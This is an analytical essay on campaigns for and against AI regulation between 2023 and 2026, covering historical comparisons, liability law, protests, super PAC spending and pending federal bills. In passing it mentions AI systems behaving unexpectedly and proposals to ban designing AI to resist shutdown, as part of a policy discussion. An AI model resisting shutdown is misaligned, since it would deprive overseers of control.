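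A hospital physicist and a machine operator in Texas reproduced one fault by quickly editing a treatment at the keyboard. The FDA then declared the machine defective and repeatedly asked the manufacturer for better corrections. After another accident exposed a different software error, the manufacturer agreed to add independent hardware protection. No mass campaign was needed because the software was part of a medical device that the FDA already regulated. Hospitals could also stop using the machine and examine it themselves.

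Patching fixed the Year 2000 problem. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers had warned about this for years, and everyone knew when it would happen, an advantage that campaigners on other future risks lack. A company could also set its own computers' clocks forward and see what failed.

American organisations spent roughly $100 billion fixing the Y2K bug. Bank regulators inspected banks' preparations, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies to disclose theirs. The work met little organised opposition because most of the firms paying for it were protecting themselves. Congress mainly helped the firms, with a 1998 law that encouraged them to share information and a 1999 law that limited lawsuits over failures.

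Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been a hoax. Some systems did fail, including a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But countries such as Italy and Russia had spent far less on preparing and had few serious problems, which supported the sceptics. The economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that fixing most systems after they failed would have been cheaper.

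Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on old computers and benefited from repairs that suppliers had already made elsewhere. Both sides are probably partly right, because the flaw was real and some systems needed urgent repair, but fear of blame led organisations to check many that did not. People still disagree about how much harm the work prevented, even with a known date and countries to compare.

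Makers of physical products can also fix defects silently. In 2006 General Motors approved a redesign of an ignition switch that could turn off a moving car and disable its airbags, but it kept the same part number. It did not recall cars with the old switch until 2014, and its compensation fund later linked the defect to 124 deaths. An engineer working for the parents of a woman who had died had discovered the change by comparing her car's switch with a replacement. Outsiders usually can't make such a comparison with a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, because they have no copy of the old version.

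### Blame and evidence

Companies have answered complaints about AI harms by blaming somebody else. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* recounts that OpenAI attributed the harm in the Raine case to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) gives other examples. When a hospital system that predicted sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer pointed out that customers could adjust it. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by fake authors, blamed the supplier of the articles.

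Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found no sign that those with an obvious culprit got a stronger response, as would be expected if unclear blame were the main obstacle to accountability. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in about 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a recorded response. Incidents where nobody knew the developer or the deployer made up 9.4 per cent of all incidents and 29 per cent of those with a response.

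Most of that last group involved deepfakes. In Westfield, New Jersey, for example, fake nude images of high school girls circulated among students in 2023. Parents contacted one another, held meetings and demanded action, and the case became part of a wider debate about new laws. The parents could organise without a company to blame because their children already attended the same school.

The percentages are weak evidence because only 48 incidents had a recorded response, and the database depends on news reports and a few active volunteers. Its editors had meant to record official replies from the companies, but nearly all the entries were something else, such as reactions from victims and politicians. The study therefore shows that people can mobilise without a clear culprit, but it does not show that having one makes no difference.

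Control of the evidence matters more when victims do not know they have been harmed. In 2002 intruders broke into a California state computer that held payroll records for about 265,000 public employees, including legislators. The employees did not hear about it for weeks. The legislature responded with a law that required organisations to tell Californians when somebody had obtained their unencrypted personal data. The law took effect in July 2003, but no other state had copied it by the start of 2005.

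In February 2005, ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, told about 35,000 Californians that it had sold their data to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. Officials in other states demanded to know about their own residents, and ChoicePoint notified about 110,000 more people. A similar fraud against the company, before California's notification law took effect, had attracted almost no attention. Data companies lobbied for a single, weaker federal law, but about 20 more states passed notification laws by the end of 2005, and all 50 had one by 2018.

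California's rule helped create the event that led other states to adopt it. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that notification laws also reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 per cent. This is a strong argument for AI campaigners to push early for a duty to disclose incidents, even if they want much more. But the disclosure has to reach the public, which California's current rule on loss-of-control events does not require.

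Families can hold some of the evidence in chatbot cases. The Raines found their son's conversations and showed them to reporters, which helped make the harm vivid. But families cannot see the company's records of what it knew, such as its safety tests and any warnings its systems raised. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over these records, but in January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families before a trial could make more of them public.

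### A product with no neighbours

Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, could oppose recombinant DNA research because Harvard wanted to do it near their homes. Risks from software such as chatbots, by contrast, might affect people who are scattered, most of whom have never met.

Most consumer products also lack a site where the people they affect can meet. The parents of children harmed by thalidomide were scattered, and found one another through newspapers. Parents worried about software can meet at a school, as they did in Westfield, or through a lawyer. Software can also affect people who live near something physical that it organises or needs. Airbnb's opponents lived beside its rentals, and people have protested against the data centres that AI needs. The lack of a site therefore makes it harder to start a campaign against the software itself, but no harder than starting one against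 a drug.

### When software becomes a product

American product liability law developed around physical goods. Courts have often treated software as a service or a form of speech, and companies' terms of use usually limit what customers can claim. Someone hurt by software often has to prove that its maker was careless, which someone hurt by a defective toaster may not have to do. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let Garcia's product liability claims proceed where they concerned the design of Character.AI's app. Because the case settled, no higher court will review that decision.

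The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

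The directive addresses several of the supposed advantages of software firms:

- Evidence: once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or its role in the harm if technical complexity makes either excessively hard to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.
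- Blame: an injured person can claim the full amount from any company that is liable, and that company cannot pay less because a third party contributed. It may still pay less if the injured person was at fault, so OpenAI's argument about misuse would remain available.
- Patches: a company that still controls its software cannot escape liability by showing that a later update caused the defect, or that the defect came from a missing safety update. But releasing a better version does not in itself prove that the old one was defective.

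The rules apply to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), which corrects an earlier date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. A directive generally binds companies in a country only once that country has put it into national law, and by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not published a draft by 4 December.

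The directive will help most with harms like those in the chatbot cases. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss, and businesses cannot claim. A company can also avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a country removes that defence, as Finland has long done. A developer might well use this defence after a new kind of AI failure.

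A separate proposal for an AI liability directive would have helped people bring claims based on fault. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, but it is now back under discussion. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest to recent incidents involving AI agents, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a split among the parties that would have to pass it. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software as a product, according to *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (Legal 500, 2026).

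The Commission proposed the product liability directive in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and two years before Garcia sued. Legislators therefore extended liability to AI without chatbot victims pressing for it, probably because they were updating an old law for all products. But nobody can sue until damage has occurred, and liability deters a company poorly if a catastrophe would cost more than the company is worth.

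### Which claims survive

| Case | Trigger | Supporters of action | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Overdoses, 1985–87 | Hospital physicists, the FDA | The manufacturer | Corrections under existing law |
| Year 2000 problem | A known date | Programmers, regulators, most firms | Few | Inspections, disclosure, limits on lawsuits |
| Data breaches | Payroll break-in, 2002; ChoicePoint, 2005 | State officials, consumer groups | Data companies | Notification laws in all states |
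| SOPA | Online piracy | Film and music industries | Websites, users, civil liberties groups | No law |
| EU data protection | Snowden, 2013 | Members of the European Parliament, privacy groups | Technology companies | Stronger regulation, 2016 |
| California privacy | Cambridge Analytica and a ballot initiative, 2018 | Mactaggart, privacy groups | Technology and telecoms companies | State law, 2018 |
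| Uber in New York | Rapid growth in ride-hailing | City officials, drivers | Uber and its riders | No limit in 2015, licence freeze in 2018 |
| Chatbots and children | Teenagers' deaths | Parents, lawyers, child safety groups | Business groups, some civil liberties groups | State laws, federal bills pending |

Software firms have rallied users against regulation, but the rules in question would have taken away something users already had, such as a cheap ride or a free website. A rule that requires safety tests before a company releases its next model takes nothing from current users, so it should be harder to rally them against it. The tobacco company Philip Morris tried the same tactic in the 1990s, when it funded a "smokers' alliance" to oppose smoking bans. It had to recruit smokers first, whereas a software company can appeal to every customer through its product on the same day.

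Companies that host their software also have more control over evidence, although all powerful industries have some. General Motors knew about its faulty ignition switches, and tobacco companies knew that smoking caused cancer, long before the public did. A company that hosts its software can also withdraw a defective product so that nobody outside the company, including investigators, can examine it. Requiring companies to preserve withdrawn models and safety records would address this without restricting what they may release.

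The other claims are weaker. Patches can shorten a scandal, but they did not prevent lawsuits or state laws over chatbots. Companies in every industry blame suppliers and customers, and a chatbot developer that runs its own service has fewer others to blame than most. Blame is harder to assign when anyone can download and alter a model, because the original developer may not know who is using it. Software has no neighbours who might object to it, but neither do most other products. Liability law is also starting to change.

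What campaigners had prepared explains the outcomes better than any of these features. Software companies are formidable opponents, but they have lost to people who had a rule ready. Snowden's disclosures strengthened a law already in draft, California's privacy law had a ballot initiative behind it, and other states could copy an existing breach law.

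## The campaigns for and against AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

When campaigners first asked for limits on advanced AI, they had no bill ready and began by appealing to the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. No pause or moratorium followed. By early December 2026 unions, churches and parents' groups had joined the campaign, and three US states had laws on frontier AI, but Congress had not passed one.

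### From expert letters to a broad declaration

The pause letter of March 2023 eventually had 31,810 signatures, including those of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who soon started his own AI company. Its signatories also asked for new regulators, a system for tracking large amounts of computing power, outside audits, and liability for harm. When the six months were up, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and the emphasis moved from voluntary restraint to law.

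In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The group's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was easy to sign because it committed them to nothing. It still helped campaigners, since opponents could no longer claim that only outsiders took extinction seriously. But it also made sceptics suspicious, as some of the signatories were selling the technology they warned about.

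In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the next major statement, a much more demanding call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) names Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among the signatories. The institute's announcement, which it republished as Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), also lists five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures.

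The announcement also shows how campaigners can overstate their support. In the institute's poll, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent did not want a race to build it. He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent who supported unregulated development from 100, which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent.

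| Text | Main demand | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | Mostly researchers and people in technology |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | AI scientists and heads of AI companies |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | Scientists, religious leaders, celebrities, political figures from left and right |
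| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles, including the same ban | Unions, religious bodies, family, consumer and AI safety groups |

The Pro-Human AI Declaration came out of a meeting at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, about 90 people attended and did not know who else was coming until they arrived. The organisers deliberately left out the AI industry, though technology executives had attended the institute's 2017 conference.

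The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists about 40 organisations. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Parents RISE!, as well as groups such as PauseAI that campaign mainly about catastrophe. Olson's theory suggests that existing organisations like these are more useful allies than another list of famous names.

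The organisations did not need to agree on much. Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026) describes principles on keeping humans in charge, concentrated power, human experience, liberty and corporate responsibility. Signatories wanted companies to label AI systems as AI, and executives to face criminal liability for certain serious harms. The text on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* also calls for an off switch for powerful systems and a ban on designing AI to resist shutdown. A teachers' union and a conservative think tank can both support all of this, because they do not have to agree on which principles to give up when a legislature will pass only some of them.

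### Catastrophe, present harms and "slow down"

The pause letter divided potential allies within days. It cited a 2021 critique of language models as evidence of serious risks. The researchers who wrote it replied, in a statement from the DAIR Institute (2023), that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from what people and companies were doing with it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

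They also agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, so the two sides wanted fairly similar rules but justified them differently. A company with excellent labour practices may still be dangerous to someone who mainly fears a future system that nobody can control, while someone who worries more about how companies treat people may object that talk of uncontrollable machines can excuse the people in charge of them.

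Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that individuals may be able to worry about both, but organisations have to choose. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, a super PAC led by an AI safety advocate backed Representative Valerie Foushee, while Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed her challenger. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Sanders adviser Faiz Shakir accused established safety groups of "coziness" with AI development. It also quotes the analyst Anton Leicht, who expects environmental and labour groups to prevail over safety groups when their aims conflict, because they have more members and bigger lobbies.

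Some safety campaigners distrust their allies as well. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to a London protest that PauseAI organised with the left-leaning group Pull the Plug. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes him complaining that it felt like a generic protest against big technology companies and that he did not want to support it.

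At that protest, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the crowd that people with very different concerns had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down". The phrase does not specify what should slow down. Someone who fears extinction wants companies to stop training more powerful models. That would do little for the illustrators who attended, because existing models can imitate their work. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that one musician wanted to license legitimate uses of AI instead, which would not necessarily stop anyone from training a more powerful model.

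A usable demand would also have to specify who must slow down, who checks compliance, and what would end the restriction. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the main San Francisco protest of March 2026, asked AI companies to commit to a pause if every other company did the same. When a journalist asked Hassabis in January whether he would support such a pause, he answered "I think so". This was a limited concession, because each company can wait for the others and the condition may never be met. Leaving out these details helped Trazzi attract more people, but someone would have to settle them before a pause could begin.

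### Protests and planning meetings

Protests specifically against advanced AI have grown quickly, but they are still small.

| Protest | Attendance |
|---|---|
| London, February 2026 | About 300 at its peak; 500 over the day, by an organiser's count |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | About 200; another estimate runs from a few dozen to a couple of hundred |
| London, November 2026 | "Hundreds" |

Earlier American protests had drawn about 25 people, according to Understanding AI, and a PauseAI protest in London the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. The November march called for a pause and tighter regulation, and followed months of news about AI systems behaving unexpectedly. The report in Yeni Şafak is too vague to show whether the march was larger than the one in February.

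On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he had written about extinction from AI and had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Police also arrested two people for shooting at the house within the next two days, but they reportedly had no connection to him.

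The attack exposes a difficulty for a movement whose message is that a few named companies may kill everyone, even though PauseAI is not responsible for everyone who posts on an open server. Transformer's article argues that safety groups spent years talking to researchers and officials, and raised the alarm before building a broad movement that could direct people's fear into politics. The argument is plausible, but large movements have violent followers too, and one attack cannot show what would have prevented it.

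Opponents of data centres turn out in much larger numbers relative to the local population. In September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. An official said about three people usually attend. More than a hundred spoke against a proposed billion-dollar data centre, and the meeting went on past 2 a.m. Unlike people worried about superintelligence, these residents had a site, a deadline and a local body with the power to reject the project.

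In November 2026 voters also passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data centre capacity. If that happened, local campaigns might slow AI more than any safety law has.

Few of these people are likely to stay for other aims. Almost two-thirds of the Howell speakers mentioned water, and someone who opposes a data centre because of water has won once the developer leaves, even if it then builds elsewhere. Some AI safety advocates also think the water argument is greatly exaggerated, which makes it awkward for them to recruit people with it.

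In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to join the causes in one bill. It would ban data centre construction nationwide until Congress passed a law that made AI safe, shared its economic gains and stopped it from raising electricity bills. The bill gave local opponents a reason to care about national AI policy. But it did not define "safe", so supporters could disagree for years about when construction should restart.

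### The case against, and who pays for it

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI rules, mainly argues that the country needs a national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws, and that more rules could stifle innovation and give ground to China. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* attributes the second argument more generally to critics of regulation. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* notes that White House officials and technology executives have made the same complaint about the Future of Life Institute.

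The strength of these arguments depends on the rule. A pause that bound only American companies would give Chinese ones time to catch up, and a ban on American data centres might move construction abroad. A duty to publish safety plans would burden a large company far less than either. The patchwork argument is stronger against the many different state bills on chatbots and children than against the few state laws on frontier AI, which are fairly similar. Even so, a company would rather answer to one regulator than to three, and other states could pass stricter laws.

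In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had sought rules that would bankrupt them.

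That is a fair reason to look closely at what the executives want. However, a slowdown that applied to every company would not necessarily bankrupt any of them, and it could suit a leading company that feared being overtaken. Executives who would benefit from a rule can still be right about the risk.

Leslie Eastman made a related charge on a conservative website after a march in San Francisco that month. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026) described the marchers as a "small but vocal contingent" with apocalyptic predictions. Professional campaigners have tried to raise concern, and the Future of Life Institute alone planned to spend up to $8 million on advertising in five states. But independent pollsters had found majority support for stricter rules, and the industry was advertising too. Polls cannot rule out a more careful version of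 the objection, that the concern is sincere but comes from an availability cascade.

Leading the Future, a network on the industry's side, started in August 2025 and says it raised $125 million by the end of that year. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) lists the network's largest named donors as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network has one affiliate for Democrats, one for Republicans and a non-profit arm, Build American AI, that can run advertisements without naming its donors.

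Campaign groups may not spend all the money they announce. In March 2026 a group friendly to Trump, Innovation Council Action, claimed to have $100 million to promote the president's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of the group spending any of it on elections or online advertising. An announcement like this may still frighten politicians, which could be part of its purpose.

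### State laws and the fight over pre-emption

In 2024 the California legislature passed the first important bill, SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

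Wiener then introduced a weaker bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, but not to prove that their models are safe. New York's RAISE Act, written by State Assembly member Alex Bores, followed in December. According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, it requires developers to publish their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* describes the final text as "severely weakened", and Bores later proposed a federal law that would bring back independent safety tests.

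In 2026 Illinois went further and passed a law that requires outside auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans. Campaigners had lost the strongest bill, accepted weaker ones and then started to add to them. Federal pre-emption threatened to end this process by stopping states from building on each other's laws.

Opponents of state regulation had already tried pre-emption without offering much in return. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill also failed. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for pre-empting them, which Build American AI urged Congress to adopt, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online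 Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a more serious offer in June, when they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies develop models, but still let states regulate how people use them. In exchange, large developers would have had to undergo regular audits by licensed outside organisations, which would judge whether the developers' precautions were adequate and whether they followed them.

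The draft divided campaigners who had appeared united in March. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, among the critics of pre-emption. Two industry bodies, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, which suggests they were willing to accept audits in exchange for relief from state laws.

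AI safety advocates disagreed among themselves, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains. Supporters of the deal thought that the federal government urgently needed to start building the expertise to regulate AI, and that waiting for a better Congress could waste time. Others pointed out that Congress had never passed a frontier AI law, so taking power from the states meant giving up the only places where advocates had won. They also feared that some child safety laws would count as rules on AI development.

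Which side was right depends partly on how soon a catastrophe could happen. If one could happen within two years, a flawed federal system now may be worth more than a good one later. If it is ten years away, three years without new state laws is a smaller loss, but there is also less reason to accept a bad deal.

### What Congress was considering in December 2026

On 23 July 2026, two days after news broke of the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. The commerce secretary could also restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared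 Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September.

The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their advanced systems. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill goes further than the 2025 statement, whose signatories wanted a ban that could end. It also defines superintelligence more broadly, including systems that only match human cognitive performance. A company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether an existing model already meets that definition.

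By 4 December, three larger proposals were competing, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluations and a new regulator | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Advanced models need approval before release | Would need Republican votes in the Senate |
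| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

None of the three would override stricter state laws. Only six months earlier, such pre-emption had been a condition of getting a federal bill. The Democrats had since won both houses of Congress, so they had less need to offer it. Industry groups could still get it restored during negotiations.

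Any of these bills that the old Congress does not pass will lapse when it ends, and their sponsors will have to start again. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Hashim, writing the day after the election, thought the Democrats might have 56 seats, so they would need four Republicans as well as the president's signature. He expected a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act within the first few months of 2027. That forecast may be optimistic. Irwin, Hashim and Ford's *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026), published two days later, points out that the winning Democrats agree on little in AI policy. They had also put forward many plans before the election that were competing to become the party's position, as Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) describes.

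### What the super PACs bought

Two networks funded largely by people in the AI industry spent more than $117 million between them on the 2026 elections. Public First supports stricter rules, and Leading the Future supports lighter federal ones. NDTV Profit published the figures for spending and winners shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
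|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Success rate | 59% | 85% |
| Spending per candidate backed | About $3.7 million | About $1.1 million |

The last row is only a rough guide, because both totals include money spent against candidates.

Leading the Future's higher success rate does not show that it had more influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates had each had a 95 per cent chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had an even chance. It could then have expected 42 winners without spending anything. If all 17 of Public First's candidates had had an even chance, Public First could have expected eight or nine winners. Ten would be slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference. A proper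 estimate would need polls or forecasts from before the groups began spending.

The networks seem to have chosen races differently. In the Texas primaries in March, Leading the Future's Republican affiliate spent about $748,000 on Chris Gober and $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann, whom Trump had endorsed. Both won outright, while all three of Public First's candidates there went to run-offs. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* suggests that Leading the Future was claiming likely winners as its own, while Public First spent where it might change the result.

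Leading the Future did badly in closer contests in November. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* names three Republicans who lost with the group's support: Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. Their losses do not prove that the support hurt them, because Democrats did very well nearly everywhere, which also helped many of Public First's candidates.

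Neither group's election results show what voters think of AI policy. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes advertisements from both networks that praised candidates for fighting for local jobs or having Trump's confidence, without mentioning AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that both networks also largely stayed out of the general election. HR NEWS cites an analysis by *The Intercept* which found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general-election races.

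Alex Bores's defeat shows that even a clear election result can be hard to interpret. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York that June, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs", according to Scripps News, but Public First had outspent Leading the Future and there were several other candidates. Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. If Leading the Future's aim was to keep supporters of regulation out of Congress, its spending did not achieve it.

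If the aim was to frighten other politicians, the attack may have worked for a time. Election results would not show this, because they do not record legislators who quietly drop a bill after seeing $8 million of attack advertisements. The attack also lost Leading the Future some donor support. Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million after protests from OpenAI staff, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

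Supporting a candidate does not guarantee agreement either. Leading the Future spent $200,000 on Moran, the co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, and more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. It may have gained access, which is more valuable to its side than to Public First's. A federal law has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, so opponents need to block it at only one of these stages. An 85 per cent success rate could therefore be valuable in Congress even if the spending did not change the result in any race.

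### Whether this is still civil society

Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, the non-profit organisation behind the Public First network. According to Scripps News, this was half of the $80 million the group had raised. Much of the rest came from undisclosed donors. Because half its money came from one of the companies it wants to regulate, the group is hardly independent of business and fits the term "civil society" poorly.

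Anthropic could gain from stricter rules. If it already spends more on safety than its rivals, a law that makes them spend more too would remove a disadvantage. Rules can also burden smaller competitors, although the June draft's main obligations applied only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Or Anthropic's leaders may simply believe the statement Amodei signed in 2023. Any of these motives, alone or together, could explain the donation.

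Some campaigners accept the money reluctantly. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, a progressive group that tracks Leading the Future's spending, told The New Republic that he would prefer that neither network existed, but was glad that some of the money supported regulation. This is close to Wansley's advice to fight fire with fire. Without that money, only the industry's opponents of regulation might have had a large budget in the 2026 election. Safety groups such as Guardrails Alliance also spent money, but much less.

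The unions, churches and parents' groups that signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration existed before Anthropic's donations and do not depend on them, so the campaign as a whole is more than a dispute between companies. The campaign's electoral arm is better described as an alliance between Anthropic and people who share some of its aims, and it will probably last only while they do. Those aims may diverge over the SAFE AI Act, which could let the government limit how quickly Anthropic's own models improve.

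## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe have hoped that a smaller incident would prompt regulation before one happens. The July 2026 incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", according to TechSpot, was a candidate. By early December it had led to letters, investigations and bills, but no federal law and no clear change in public opinion.

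### The dispute over warning shots

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, had argued against this hope a year earlier in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025). She objected that it is callous to wish for a disaster one is trying to prevent, and that relying on one would not work. In her view, an event rouses people only if it confirms a danger they already had in mind, they quickly recognise what has happened, and they know what to do next.

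Elmore imagined an AI system that runs intensive care machines and causes several thousand deaths. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest. Elmore expected such an event usually to result in "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy", unless campaigners had educated people beforehand.

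One reader replied by citing the essayist Gwern, who argues that calling an event a "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation. Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so anyone who doubts the danger can call it a minor bug. People can read the Cold War's near misses, for example, as evidence either that nuclear war almost happened or that it was never likely.

Another reader, Stefan Torges, defended a moderate version of the hope. Torges cited the theory that shocks open opportunities for new policy, and the burst of policymaking after ChatGPT's release, although little of it lasted. Torges agreed that campaigners need to prepare for such opportunities, so Torges and Elmore disagree mostly about how much an unprepared public would respond.

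Elmore's argument is difficult to refute because, whether or not an incident produces laws, the result can be attributed to how well campaigners had prepared people. A fair test has to look at what was in place before the incident. In this case, a majority of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly and Congress already had a detailed draft bill, so conditions were fairly good for a warning shot to produce laws.

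### What happened and when people learned of it

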